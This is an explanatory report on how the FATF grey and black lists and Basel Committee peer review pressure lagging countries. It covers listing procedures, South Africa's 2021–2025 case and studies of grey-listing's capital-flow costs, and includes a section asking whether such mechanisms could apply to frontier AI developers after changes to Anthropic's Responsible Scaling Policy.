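# Grey-listing and peer pressure on laggards in anti-money-laundering and bank capital regimes, and whether they could work on AI developers

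## What are the FATF and the Basel Committee, and why does their weakest member matter?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and assesses how well countries meet them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors. Its members agree on minimum standards for bank capital and liquidity, then put them into their own law. Neither body can order a government to do anything. Both still spend much of their effort on laggards, countries whose safeguards fall clearly below the agreed standard, because weak controls in one country can hurt people in others.

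### Two bodies without power to command

The FATF began as a temporary forum. The leaders of the G7 countries and the president of the European Commission formed it in 1989 with members from their own governments and eight other countries, and by April 1990 it had issued forty recommendations for fighting money laundering, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. The FATF now lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. Nine regional bodies extend the same standards to non-member countries.

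Under the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), a member country promises to implement the recommendations in full and to undergo mutual evaluation, a peer review of its laws and how well they work in practice, the results of which the FATF publishes. But the Mandate "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", so these promises are political, and a country that breaks one does not violate a treaty. Members decide by consensus in a plenary that meets at least three times a year.

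Central bankers from the large industrial countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt had left banks abroad unpaid. The Committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, which together oversee more than 90% of the world's banking assets, according to *Basel Committee at 50* (Das and Byres, 2024). Byres is a former secretary general of the Committee. Its best-known standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with capital of 8 against loans of 100 can write off 8 before it is insolvent.

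The Basel Committee's legal position is much the same as the FATF's. Under its *Charter*, it has no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions "do not have legal force". Members commit themselves to put the standards into domestic law within an agreed time and to let their peers review the result. The standards are minimum requirements, so members may go beyond them. The Charter contains no penalty for lateness, which is common. The final parts of Basel III, the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, were due to take effect on 1 January 2023, with a longer phase-in for some elements. The Committee reported that, as of 30 September 2026, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published all of the rules and 47% had brought all of them into effect. It expects the work to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027, so most of the members that haven't finished appear to be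 slow rather than unwilling.

### The weakest-link formula

How much one laggard matters to everyone else depends on how the separate efforts combine. Write e₁, e₂, …, eₙ for the efforts of n participants. In a pure case of weakest-link risk, the protection that all of them enjoy equals the smallest effort:

protection = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

The usual illustration is a dyke around an island. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch keeps nobody drier. In other problems, such as cutting carbon emissions, protection is the sum of everyone's efforts, and a unit of effort helps equally whoever makes it. In a third kind, protection depends only on the best performer. If several laboratories are looking for the same vaccine, only one needs to find it.

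Suppose that three countries detect laundering with probabilities of 60%, 60% and 10%, and that a launderer knows these figures and can use whichever country he likes. He picks the third and runs a 10% risk. If one of the strict countries now spends heavily and lifts its detection rate to 80%, his risk is still 10%, since he was never going there. If the lax country moves from 10% to 30%, his risk triples. The same two improvements look quite different under the other formulas:

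| How efforts combine | Start (60, 60, 10) | A strict country improves (80, 60, 10) | The lax country improves (60, 60, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Sum | 130 | 150 | 150 |
| Maximum | 60 | 80 | 60 |

A launderer who chose among the three countries at random would face their average risk, which is a third of the sum in the table. That risk would rise from about 43% to 50% under either improvement. So the case for concentrating on laggards depends on launderers knowing where controls are weak and acting on it.

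Even on that assumption, raising a laggard helps only up to a point. Once the third country reaches 60%, it matches the others, and further progress there only sends the launderer elsewhere. And if two countries are at 10%, raising one to 30% achieves nothing while the other stays at 10%. By weakest-link reasoning, then, a regime has to reach nearly every country, members or not, which is presumably one reason the FATF works through its regional bodies. The ministers came close to this reasoning in the Mandate, where they wrote of states and armed groups that exploit "lax laws or weak oversight in some countries" to pay for weapons of mass destruction.

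### Why neither regime fits exactly

A real launderer cannot change countries for free. He needs companies, accounts and helpers in the new country, the transfer itself may draw attention, and he usually wants the money to end up somewhere he can spend it. Suppose he holds $1 million in one of the countries with a 60% chance of detection, and loses all of it if the authorities detect him. Staying costs him $600,000 on average, while moving to the country with a 10% chance costs him $100,000 on average plus the expense of the move. If that expense is $200,000, he moves, and the weakest-link formula describes his choice well enough.

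If moving costs $600,000, however, he stays, and his expected loss depends on his own country's controls. If that country then raises its detection rate to 80%, his expected loss at home climbs to $800,000, the lax country becomes the cheaper choice at $700,000, and he moves the money there. The strict country's effort cost him another $100,000, but it also pushed his money to the laggard. The minimum formula is the limiting case in which moving costs nothing. The higher the cost of moving, the more each country's own controls matter.

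Banking fits the formula less well. A lax regulator can do direct harm abroad, because when a thinly capitalised bank fails, the foreign banks that lent to it lose money, and lenders may become wary of similar banks elsewhere. But this harm grows with the size of the bank, so poor supervision does much less of it in a small market than in New York or London. Under its Charter, the Committee therefore considers how important a country's banking sector is to international stability before it recommends admission. A strict country also keeps much of the benefit of its strictness, because its own banks are better able to survive a shock wherever the shock begins.

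A lax country also does harm through competition. Suppose a bank must fund loans of 100 with capital of 8, while a foreign rival needs only 4. If shareholders expect 12% a year and the banks' lenders expect 3%, the strict country's bank pays 3.72 a year for its funding and the rival pays 3.36. The rival can then charge about a third of a percentage point less, which is a lot in lending to large companies. (The true gap is probably smaller, since shareholders should accept a lower return from a bank with more capital.) The strict country's bankers lose customers and complain to their regulator, who is then tempted to loosen the rules.

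American and British regulators pressed for the first Basel accord, of 1988, partly because they thought Japanese banks enjoyed such an advantage, and the Charter still lists a "level playing field" among internationally active banks as an aim. Das and Byres recall that some jurisdictions later resisted parts of Basel III on grounds of national interest as memories of 2008 faded, and that the burden on banks was another source of resistance.

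Other countries can do more about competitive loosening than about weakest-link harm. A determined launderer gets money through the lax country however strict the others are. Competitive loosening does damage only if other countries loosen their rules too, and the main harm to a country that doesn't is lost business. So bank supervisors can do some good just by assuring one another that most of them are keeping to the rules. That assurance helps much less against laundering, because the laggard itself has to change.

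Governments and supervisors have used three tools to bring that about without the power to command it. The first is public listing, the FATF's speciality. Its grey list ("jurisdictions under increased monitoring") names countries that have committed to reforms by set dates, and its black list names high-risk countries against which it calls for extra checks or countermeasures. The second is peer review, which both bodies use, though the Basel Committee began only in 2012 with the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which members grade one another's rules. The third is the market access penalty, which removes or restricts the right to do business in a market for failing a standard. Neither the FATF nor the Basel Committee can impose one itself; only a government or regulator that controls access to a market worth entering can.

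### Why the question arises for AI

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a version of the same problem. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has rewritten its safety rules partly because of it. It first published these rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy is a safety framework, a developer's public statement of which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

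Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger protection against theft than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train an equally or more capable model until it could provide that protection. A footnote contained an exception, although many readers took the pledge to be unconditional. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the ground that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

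In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the footnote an escape clause and conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle. They add that Anthropic did not correct the impression that it had made a binding pledge.

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and attributed the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. The passage remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

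Besides competition, Anthropic's announcement (2026) cited tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security measures that no company could achieve alone. But an executive was blunt about competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

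Anthropic's remaining promises depend openly on other companies. It keeps some safeguards whatever its rivals do, but lists stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry and will not commit to following them alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case and Anthropic has yet to match them. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause when the policy does not require it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if others lagged, but now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if others do the same or if it is well ahead. They accept that the collective action problem is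 real, but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's remark about the pace describes something closer to competitive loosening among banks than to a weakest link. AI also has a counterpart to the money launderer in the person who wants help with a biological weapon and looks for the developer with the poorest safeguards, though a lax developer is useful to that person only if its model is capable enough to help. Researchers dispute how far AI safety depends on the least careful developer. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer. Until governments arrange that, it suggests, standards organisations and auditors might "enforce high quality for private AI developers via voluntary mechanisms".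 They would then have to deal with laggards much as the FATF and the Basel Committee do, without the power to give orders.

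## How does a country get onto the FATF grey list, and how does it get off?

Most countries get onto the grey list by doing poorly in a mutual evaluation and then failing to fix enough of the problems within a year. To get off, they must complete an action plan, which is a list of reforms and deadlines agreed with the FATF, and then convince a team of visiting experts that the reforms will last. The whole process, from evaluation to removal from the list, took South Africa more than four years.

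### The list of 2000

The FATF's first list worked differently. In February 2000 it published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories", mostly places where bank secrecy, loose company registration or a refusal to share information hindered foreign investigators. That June it named fifteen, including Russia, Israel, Liechtenstein and the Cayman Islands, and it added eight more in 2001. To get off the list, a government had to pass and begin to apply laws that met the FATF's objections. The FATF called for countermeasures against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar, which moved too slowly. By October 2006 it had removed all 23 names from the list, with Myanmar the last to come off.

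The FATF had stopped adding names well before that. Its members judged non-members by criteria written for that purpose, but examined one another under the FATF's own recommendations and had no list for members. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, whose members included the listed countries, wanted assessments to be voluntary and the same for everyone. In 2002 they agreed to help assess countries against the FATF's standards, on condition that the FATF held off naming any more.

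The FATF began the present process in 2007 and strengthened it in 2009, when the G20 governments were asking for a public list of high-risk countries. It published the first lists under this process in February 2010. The process starts with an evaluation, which uses the same method for members and non-members, and gives a country time to respond before the FATF names it. A grey-listed country has also agreed to a plan for getting off the list, which no country on the 2000 list had done.

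### Evaluation and referral

Experts from other countries carry out the mutual evaluation under the FATF or one of its nine regional bodies, though the IMF or the World Bank sometimes leads one instead. The FATF's (2024) procedures require assessors to judge separately whether the country has the required laws, regulations and institutions (technical compliance) and whether they work (effectiveness).

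For technical compliance, the experts rate the country on each of the FATF's 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they rate it as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "immediate outcomes", the results that a working system should produce, such as convicting money launderers and confiscating the proceeds of crime. A country can easily do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness, because a parliament can make laundering a crime in a few weeks, while police and prosecutors may need years to win convictions.

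The evaluation is slow. A country must submit an account of its laws about 15 months before the plenary discusses the report. The report then goes through a final check for quality and consistency after the plenary. For example, the October 2026 plenary adopted reports on Mexico and the United States, which the FATF will publish in December.

Poor ratings send a country to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF body that runs the listing process. According to the FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, any one of these results is enough:

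- ratings of non-compliant or partially compliant on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations
- ratings of non-compliant or partially compliant on three or more of six core Recommendations (numbers 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20), which cover the crime of money laundering, the crime of financing terrorism, the freezing of terrorists' assets, checks on customers, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions
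- low or moderate effectiveness on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low
- low effectiveness on six or more of the 11 outcomes

These thresholds are part of the process as the FATF updated it in 2015. Syria and Yemen have been on the FATF's lists since before that update. The other countries now on the grey list presumably came through the updated process, because the next round's first evaluations date only from October 2025 and a country normally gets a year's grace after its evaluation.

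The two effectiveness thresholds give some odd results near the edge. Here are four imaginary countries, none of which fails on technical compliance:

| Low | Moderate | Substantial or high | Referred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | Yes: nine are low or moderate, and two of those are low |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | Yes: six are low |

The FATF refers the country with two low ratings but not the one with five. Yet if a low rating is worth zero points, a moderate rating one and a substantial rating two, the referred country scores higher, with 11 points against 9. A country rated moderate on everything is never referred on the basis of its effectiveness ratings.

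The FATF can close such gaps because it can also review countries for reasons other than their ratings. A member or a regional body may nominate a country because of a specific risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or weapons financing. The FATF also reviews any country that doesn't participate in a regional body or that prevents the timely publication of its evaluation. Otherwise, a government expecting bad ratings could avoid review by blocking their publication.

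### From referral to removal

A country referred because of its ratings has a one-year observation period before it can be listed, in which it works with the FATF or its regional body to fix the problems. The FATF then gives priority to countries with larger financial sectors, for example those with assets of $5 billion or more, so a very small country with very poor ratings may wait a long time. The weakest-link formula would make no exception for small countries, but a launderer would probably struggle to move $100 million unnoticed through a handful of tiny banks.

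At the end of the year, one of four regional joint groups, made up of members of the FATF and its regional bodies, reviews what the country has done. The FATF (2025) explains that if this falls short, the joint group drafts an action plan in consultation with the country, and the government gives a "high-level political commitment" to complete it by the agreed dates. The country may also argue its case face to face with the joint group before the plenary meets.

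Only the plenary can put a country on the list or take it off. Its members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. A country's ratings determine whether it comes under review, but they don't oblige the plenary to list it. The plenary decides by consensus, so objections from members can keep a country off the list or on it. Critics say that politics influences these decisions, which the consensus rule allows.

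Once listed, the country reports to its joint group up to three times a year, ahead of the FATF's plenaries in February, June and October. After each plenary, the FATF publishes a short statement on the country's progress and the reforms it still has to make. A country without an immediate deadline may skip a report. Haiti and Syria did so in February 2026, and the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) reprinted its earlier statements on them with a warning that these might be out of date.

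To leave the list, a country must complete all or nearly all of its plan. The joint group then sends a team to check that the reforms are under way and that the government has the will and the institutions to sustain them. If the visit goes well, the next plenary decides whether to remove the country.

The visitors do not repeat the mutual evaluation. A country can leave the list with poor ratings on matters outside its plan, and it keeps working on those with its regional body. When Giles Thomson, the FATF's president, announced four removals on 30 October 2026, he said that leaving the list "is not the end of the road for these countries" (quoted in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). The reasons he gave for the removals were mostly about practice rather than law. Bulgaria had improved its money laundering investigations and the transparency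 of its companies, and Monaco was seizing more property it suspected came from crime. Côte d'Ivoire was cooperating better with other countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had improved at identifying and investigating terrorist financing.

Together with two removals in June, that makes six countries that left the list in 2026:

| Country | Listed | Removed | Months on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
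| Algeria | October 2024 | June 2026 | 20 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 |
| Namibia | February 2024 | June 2026 | 28 |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 36 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 48 |

The countries in the table spent an average of about 31 months on the list. A newly listed country should expect to stay longer, because the table includes only countries that have left. Syria and Yemen have been under monitoring since February 2010, or 200 months as of October 2026. The FATF concluded in 2014 that both had substantially addressed their plans on paper, but war prevented the visits required for removal.

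### South Africa, 2021 to 2025

South Africa had been a member of the FATF since 2003, so its representatives sat in the body that listed it. The plenary discussed South Africa's evaluation in June 2021, and the FATF published the report that October. The evaluators rated the country non-compliant or partially compliant on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, the threshold for a referral.

The observation period ended in October 2022, but Parliament did not pass the two main reform bills until December. By then South Africa had dealt with many, but not enough, of the evaluators' recommendations. On 24 February 2023 the plenary put the country on the grey list with an action plan of 22 items, grouped under eight weaknesses. Several items required evidence of results, such as more investigations of serious money laundering and of terrorist financing.

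By June 2024, 16 months after listing, the FATF had accepted 8 of the 22 items as addressed or largely addressed. The other 14 took 12 months, with the total rising to 16 in October 2024, 20 in February 2025 and 22 in June 2025. One likely reason progress sped up is that a country has to build up a record of investigations over a year or two before it can show an improvement, and then meets the requirements for several items at about the same time.

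The joint group's team visited at the end of July 2025. On 24 October 2025 the plenary removed South Africa, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria. Counting from one calendar month to the next, the stages lasted as follows:

| Stage | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary discussion to publication of the evaluation | June 2021 | October 2021 | 4 |
| Observation period | October 2021 | October 2022 | 12 |
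| Review and decision to list | October 2022 | February 2023 | 4 |
| Carrying out the action plan | February 2023 | June 2025 | 28 |
| Wait for the on-site visit | June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 |
| Visit to removal | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 |
| Whole process | June 2021 | October 2025 | 52 |

South Africa spent 32 of the 52 months on the list, close to the average for the countries removed in 2026. It had finished its plan four months before it was removed, and it would have stayed on the list longer if the visit had gone badly. The plenary meets only about every four months, so a country that has not quite finished its plan by one meeting stays on the list until the next, even if only a small item remains.

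South Africa knew from its 2021 ratings, 20 months before it was listed, that it would come under review. It did much of its law-making in that time, apparently in response to the threat of listing.

### What changes in the new round

The FATF started a new round of evaluations in 2024. Its plenary adopted the first nine reports over four meetings: Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025; Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026; Canada and Türkiye in June; and Mexico and the United States in October.

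This round is meant to take six years, while earlier rounds took ten on average. The FATF holds three plenaries a year, and at the present rate of nine reports in four plenaries, it would complete about 40 evaluations in six years, just enough to cover its members. The plenary decides whom to evaluate first based mainly on how long ago a country was last evaluated, then on its risks and the size of its economy and financial sector.

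A faster cycle gives a listed country less time between leaving the list and its next evaluation. Suppose a country took 52 months from plenary discussion to removal, as South Africa did. On a six-year cycle, its next evaluation would reach the plenary 20 months after removal. The country's account of its laws is due 15 months before that plenary, so it would have five months between leaving the list and starting the next examination. The FATF suggests in its procedures that, where possible, at least 12 months should separate the end of an action plan from the date the account is due. If a country is still under review on that date, the review and the new evaluation may run at the same time.

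Evaluators now also pick out the most important reforms, which the FATF calls key recommended actions, and countries have three years to carry them out. A country that fails to do so will "automatically face a range of measures" (FATF 2022), which may include a public statement of concern. This matters for countries whose ratings are too good for referral, because under the old round they could leave a known weakness alone for years with little risk of public embarrassment.

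The FATF has also changed its listing priorities to "target the countries that pose the greatest risk" to the international financial system. Under criteria announced in October 2024, it will focus on three groups among the countries that qualify for review: its own members, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income and that have more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial-sector assets, up from $5 billion. Countries on the United Nations' list of least developed countries are no longer a priority unless the FATF finds that they pose a significant risk. Even then, they may have up to two years of observation instead of one.

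The case for some such relief is that the old thresholds caught nearly all of the poorest countries and did little to distinguish the ones a launderer would want to use. Thomson reported in October 2026 that evaluators had found low effectiveness in 84% of the outcomes they had assessed in the least developed countries. That works out to about nine low ratings per country across the 11 outcomes, and six are enough for referral. The October plenary went further and agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, so that they can start with the most important reforms. Thomson said the standards themselves would stay the same.

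A poor country that the FATF passes over may become more attractive to launderers as other countries improve, because launderers look for the weakest link. The exception for countries that pose a significant risk is meant to deal with this, but it depends on FATF members noticing the change in time.

### The lists after October 2026, and the step from grey to black

The grey list began 2026 with 20 names. In February the FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, and in June it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq while removing Algeria and Namibia. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) therefore showed 22 names on 19 June. The plenary of 28–30 October removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and added nobody, which leaves 18:

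- Africa: Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan
- Americas: Bolivia, Haiti, Venezuela and the British Virgin Islands
- Asia and the Pacific: Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam
- Europe and the Middle East: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen

The black list did not change during the year. It consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

For all black-listed countries, the FATF calls for enhanced due diligence, the extra checks that a bank makes on riskier customers and transactions, and in the worst cases for countermeasures too. For grey-listed countries, it asks its members only to take its findings into account when they assess risk, without calling for enhanced due diligence, and it tells them not to cut off whole classes of customers. Banks and investors often react more strongly than the FATF asks, and their reactions cause most of the harm from grey-listing.

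FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, lists the countermeasures against North Korea. Countries should close any branches and subsidiaries of North Korean banks on their soil, limit business with North Koreans, and end their own banks' correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, in which one bank makes and receives cross-border payments for another. The FATF also calls for "effective countermeasures" against Iran, such as restricting new branches of Iranian banks. For Myanmar, it calls only for enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk, not countermeasures. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks' duties come from American law and sanctions, regardless of the FATF's lists.

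Myanmar moved from the grey list to the black list because it did not finish its action plan. According to a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026), Myanmar made its political commitment in February 2020, the plan expired in September 2021, and the FATF blacklisted the country in October 2022, when most of the items were still undone. That was 32 months after the commitment and 13 months after the deadline. The army had seized power in February 2021, so the government that made the commitment was no longer in office when the plan expired.

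Vietnam may be the next country to move to the black list. The FATF took it off an earlier monitoring list in February 2014 but put it on the grey list in June 2023, so a country that has been removed can return. Its action plan is now overdue. *Vietnam adopts action plan to combat money laundering terrorist financing* (Vietnam Law Magazine, 2026) reported that the government adopted a national programme in June 2026 meant to get the country off the list. In October the FATF still expressed "significant concern" at the pace, and said it would consider next steps unless it saw tangible improvements by February 2027. It did not specify those steps, but blacklisting is the obvious one. Vietnam has already spent 40 months on the grey list, eight more than Myanmar did before it was blacklisted. The FATF evidently has no fixed timetable for blacklisting, and it may also see more prospect of reform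 in Vietnam than it did in Myanmar.

Myanmar also has a February deadline. In October 2026 the FATF strengthened its statement on the country, urging it to act against the fraud and scam operations based there, and said it would consider countermeasures if there was no further progress by February 2027. Myanmar had been given at least two earlier deadlines. The one set in October 2025 was February 2026, according to FIAU's *FATF Public Statements* (2025), a notice from Malta's financial intelligence unit, and a later notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) gave June 2026. Both passed without countermeasures. The wording lets the FATF decide that a little progress is enough, and members may hesitate because countermeasures could also hold up humanitarian aid and the money migrants send home, which the FATF says it wants to protect. But each deadline that passes without consequences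 makes the next one easier for Myanmar's rulers to ignore.

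## What does grey-listing cost a country, and who imposes the cost?

Foreign banks and investors impose most of the cost of grey-listing, and some governments add to it. The most recent large study estimates that inflows from foreign banks and investors fall by 1.3–2.6% of a country's quarterly GDP around the time the FATF lists it. An earlier IMF estimate was about three times as large, but several other studies found little or no effect.

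Grey-listing costs a country because it changes what institutions other than the FATF think is safe or profitable. The FATF itself does not ask for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, or for de-risking, which means ending business with a whole class of customers or countries.

### How a listing reaches a payment

Suppose a coffee exporter in Kenya, which is on the grey list, sells to a roaster in Ohio. The roaster's bank sends the dollars to a large bank in New York, which credits the account that the exporter's Kenyan bank keeps there. The New York bank is the Kenyan bank's correspondent. It has never met the exporter and relies on the Kenyan bank to have checked him, but it must answer to American regulators if it handles criminal money without proper controls.

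The New York bank therefore gives a risk score to each foreign bank it serves. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks that agree on common practices against financial crime, publishes a standard questionnaire for this, which a foreign bank can fill in once and send to all its correspondents. It covers the bank's ownership, its products and customers, and its controls against laundering and sanctions evasion. But each correspondent decides for itself how to weigh the answers against the risk of the country, so two banks with identical answers may get different scores if the FATF has listed only one of their countries.

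Many banks keep their country ratings in automated compliance systems and update them only when the FATF publishes its list, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. A payment that used to go through automatically may then have to wait until an employee reviews it. The review costs money and delays the payment, even if the employee finds nothing wrong.

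The correspondent also has to decide whether the account is still worth keeping. Suppose it earns $150,000 a year from the Kenyan bank and spends $90,000 on checking and monitoring that bank. If the listing raises that expense to $170,000, the correspondent loses $20,000 a year and will probably raise its fees or close the account. An account that earned $2 million would still be well worth keeping after the same increase. So small banks are the most likely to lose their correspondents, even if their own controls are good.

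Investors have a simpler reason to react, which is that the list saves them work. A fund manager with bonds from 50 countries is unlikely to read 50 mutual evaluations, but can check a public list in a minute. The political scientist Julia Morse uses the term "market enforcement" for cases where banks and investors punish a country for a public rating without any order from the body that issued it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), describes investors as using the list as a rule of thumb for the risk of doing business with a country. It also suggests that investors want to know how others will respond. A manager who thinks the listing is unimportant may still sell if she expects other managers to sell first.

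### What governments add

Supervisors often tell firms to take account of a listing, so cautious firms find it hard to do nothing. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), for example, encourages firms to include a listing in their risk assessments, even though the FATF does not call for extra checks. A compliance officer who reads this may reasonably conclude that nobody will blame her for checking too much.

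When FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau responsible for fighting financial crime, passes on the FATF's lists, it reminds American banks that they must have controls over the accounts they keep for foreign banks. FinCEN says these controls should be based on risk and "where necessary, enhanced". American banks must also consider how well the foreign bank's home country regulates and supervises it. The National Law Review notes that a grey-listing alone does not oblige an American bank to apply enhanced due diligence to every customer with a connection to the country.

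American law also lets the government forbid banks from keeping correspondent accounts for particular foreign institutions, as it has done with Iranian and North Korean ones. Grey-listing doesn't trigger such a ban. But a foreign bank without an American correspondent has trouble making dollar payments, so even a small chance of losing one is a strong reason to worry.

Banks in the European Union must apply enhanced due diligence to customers from countries on the EU's own high-risk list, a step the FATF leaves open for grey-listed countries. The EU has had this list since 2016 and usually adds the countries that the FATF grey-lists. It exempts its own members, so the requirement did not apply to Bulgaria during its 36 months on the grey list. The EU can also ask for reforms that are not in the FATF's action plan, and it decides separately when to take a country off its list.

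This makes it hard to say how much of the cost comes from banks' own choices. A German bank that runs extra checks on a Kenyan customer may be following EU law, its own risk score or both. Most of the studies below measure the combined effect.

### The early evidence

The first statistical studies found little effect from listing. Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009) compared 38 tax havens' shares of offshore banking between 2000 and 2007, the period of the FATF's first list, and found no systematic effect, according to Kida and Paetzold. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, examined annual bank flows for 126 countries, 29 of them listed. It found no consistent effect on total flows or inflows, although outflows grew faster while a country was on the list.

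*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) uses more detailed data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The data are monthly counts of customer payments between 2004 and 2014. After the FATF listed a country, the number of payments it received from the rest of the world fell by 7–10%, while the number it sent did not change consistently.

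That pattern does not fit the simplest explanation, which is that correspondent banks closed accounts. If the New York bank closes the Kenyan bank's account, it blocks payments in both directions. A bank afraid of handling criminal money should also be especially wary of payments coming out of a listed country, but Collin and his co-authors did not find that those payments fell. Nor did the fall in payments into listed countries come mainly from the countries that people most often blame for de-risking. Perhaps foreign firms became less willing to buy from or invest in listed countries, which would reduce only the payments going in.

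A fall in the number of payments is also a poor guide to how much money a country has lost. A country might receive 100 payments a month, 90 of them for $500 and ten for $100,000. Losing eight of the small payments would reduce the total by $4,000, or 0.4%, while losing eight of the large ones would reduce it by $800,000, or 77%.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse estimated that listing reduced inflows to a country's banks by about 15–16%. She measured inflows by the growth of what banks in 39 countries owed abroad from 2010 to 2015. In later work she put the reduction at roughly 11–13%.

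Only ten of Morse's 39 countries were on the grey list, so one unusual country could change the result a lot. If ten countries fell by an average of 15%, and one of them fell by 60%, the other nine would average only 10%. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran her model in 2020 with a wider range of countries, and the effect disappeared, which they blamed on her choice of cases. Lagarda and Verastegui cite the pair's later article, *The Limits of Enforcement in Global Financial Governance* (2024), as further evidence that the results depend on which countries a researcher includes and what counts as a listing.

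### The IMF estimate

Kida and Paetzold studied more kinds of capital flow than Morse did, using quarterly data for 2000–2017 on foreign direct investment (in which a foreign company builds or buys a lasting stake in a business), purchases of shares and bonds, and bank loans and other credit. Their sample had 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing, but gaps in the data reduced it to 81 for the main analysis. Of these, 28 had been on the list.

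They had to separate the effect of listing from everything else that moves capital, such as American interest rates or a country's credit rating. They started with 2,842 candidate variables, many of them versions or combinations of the same few dozen. They narrowed these down with lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that do little to improve a prediction. They ran it once for capital inflows and once for listing, then controlled for the variables selected in either run. Otherwise, a variable that influences both could make listing look more or less harmful than it is.

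Total inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP in the period from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. The 95% confidence interval for this average ran from 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other inflows by 3.6%. (They estimated each of these separately, which is why they don't add up to 7.6%.)

The size of the fall depends on the length of the period. It is 4.8% with one quarter on either side of the listing and 8.2% with four. The longer period includes investors who react early or late, but also more of the other events that affected the country.

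Some of the lost money may have come in by informal routes. Kida and Paetzold checked the unexplained part of each country's international accounts, which should rise if people begin to avoid the banks. It rose slightly around the time of listing, but not enough to account for most of the fall in inflows.

### The 2026 estimates

Lagarda and Verastegui used data up to 2024 for 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. They added data on currency transactions and, for 2010–2017, on the value of payments recorded in messages between banks. They also separated two questions that earlier researchers had tended to combine.

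In the quarters around a listing, capital inflows fell below their expected level by an estimated 2.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, and bank inflows by 1.8–2.1%, based on the study's two main methods. Capital inflows and bank inflows overlap, so adding the two figures would count some of the money twice.

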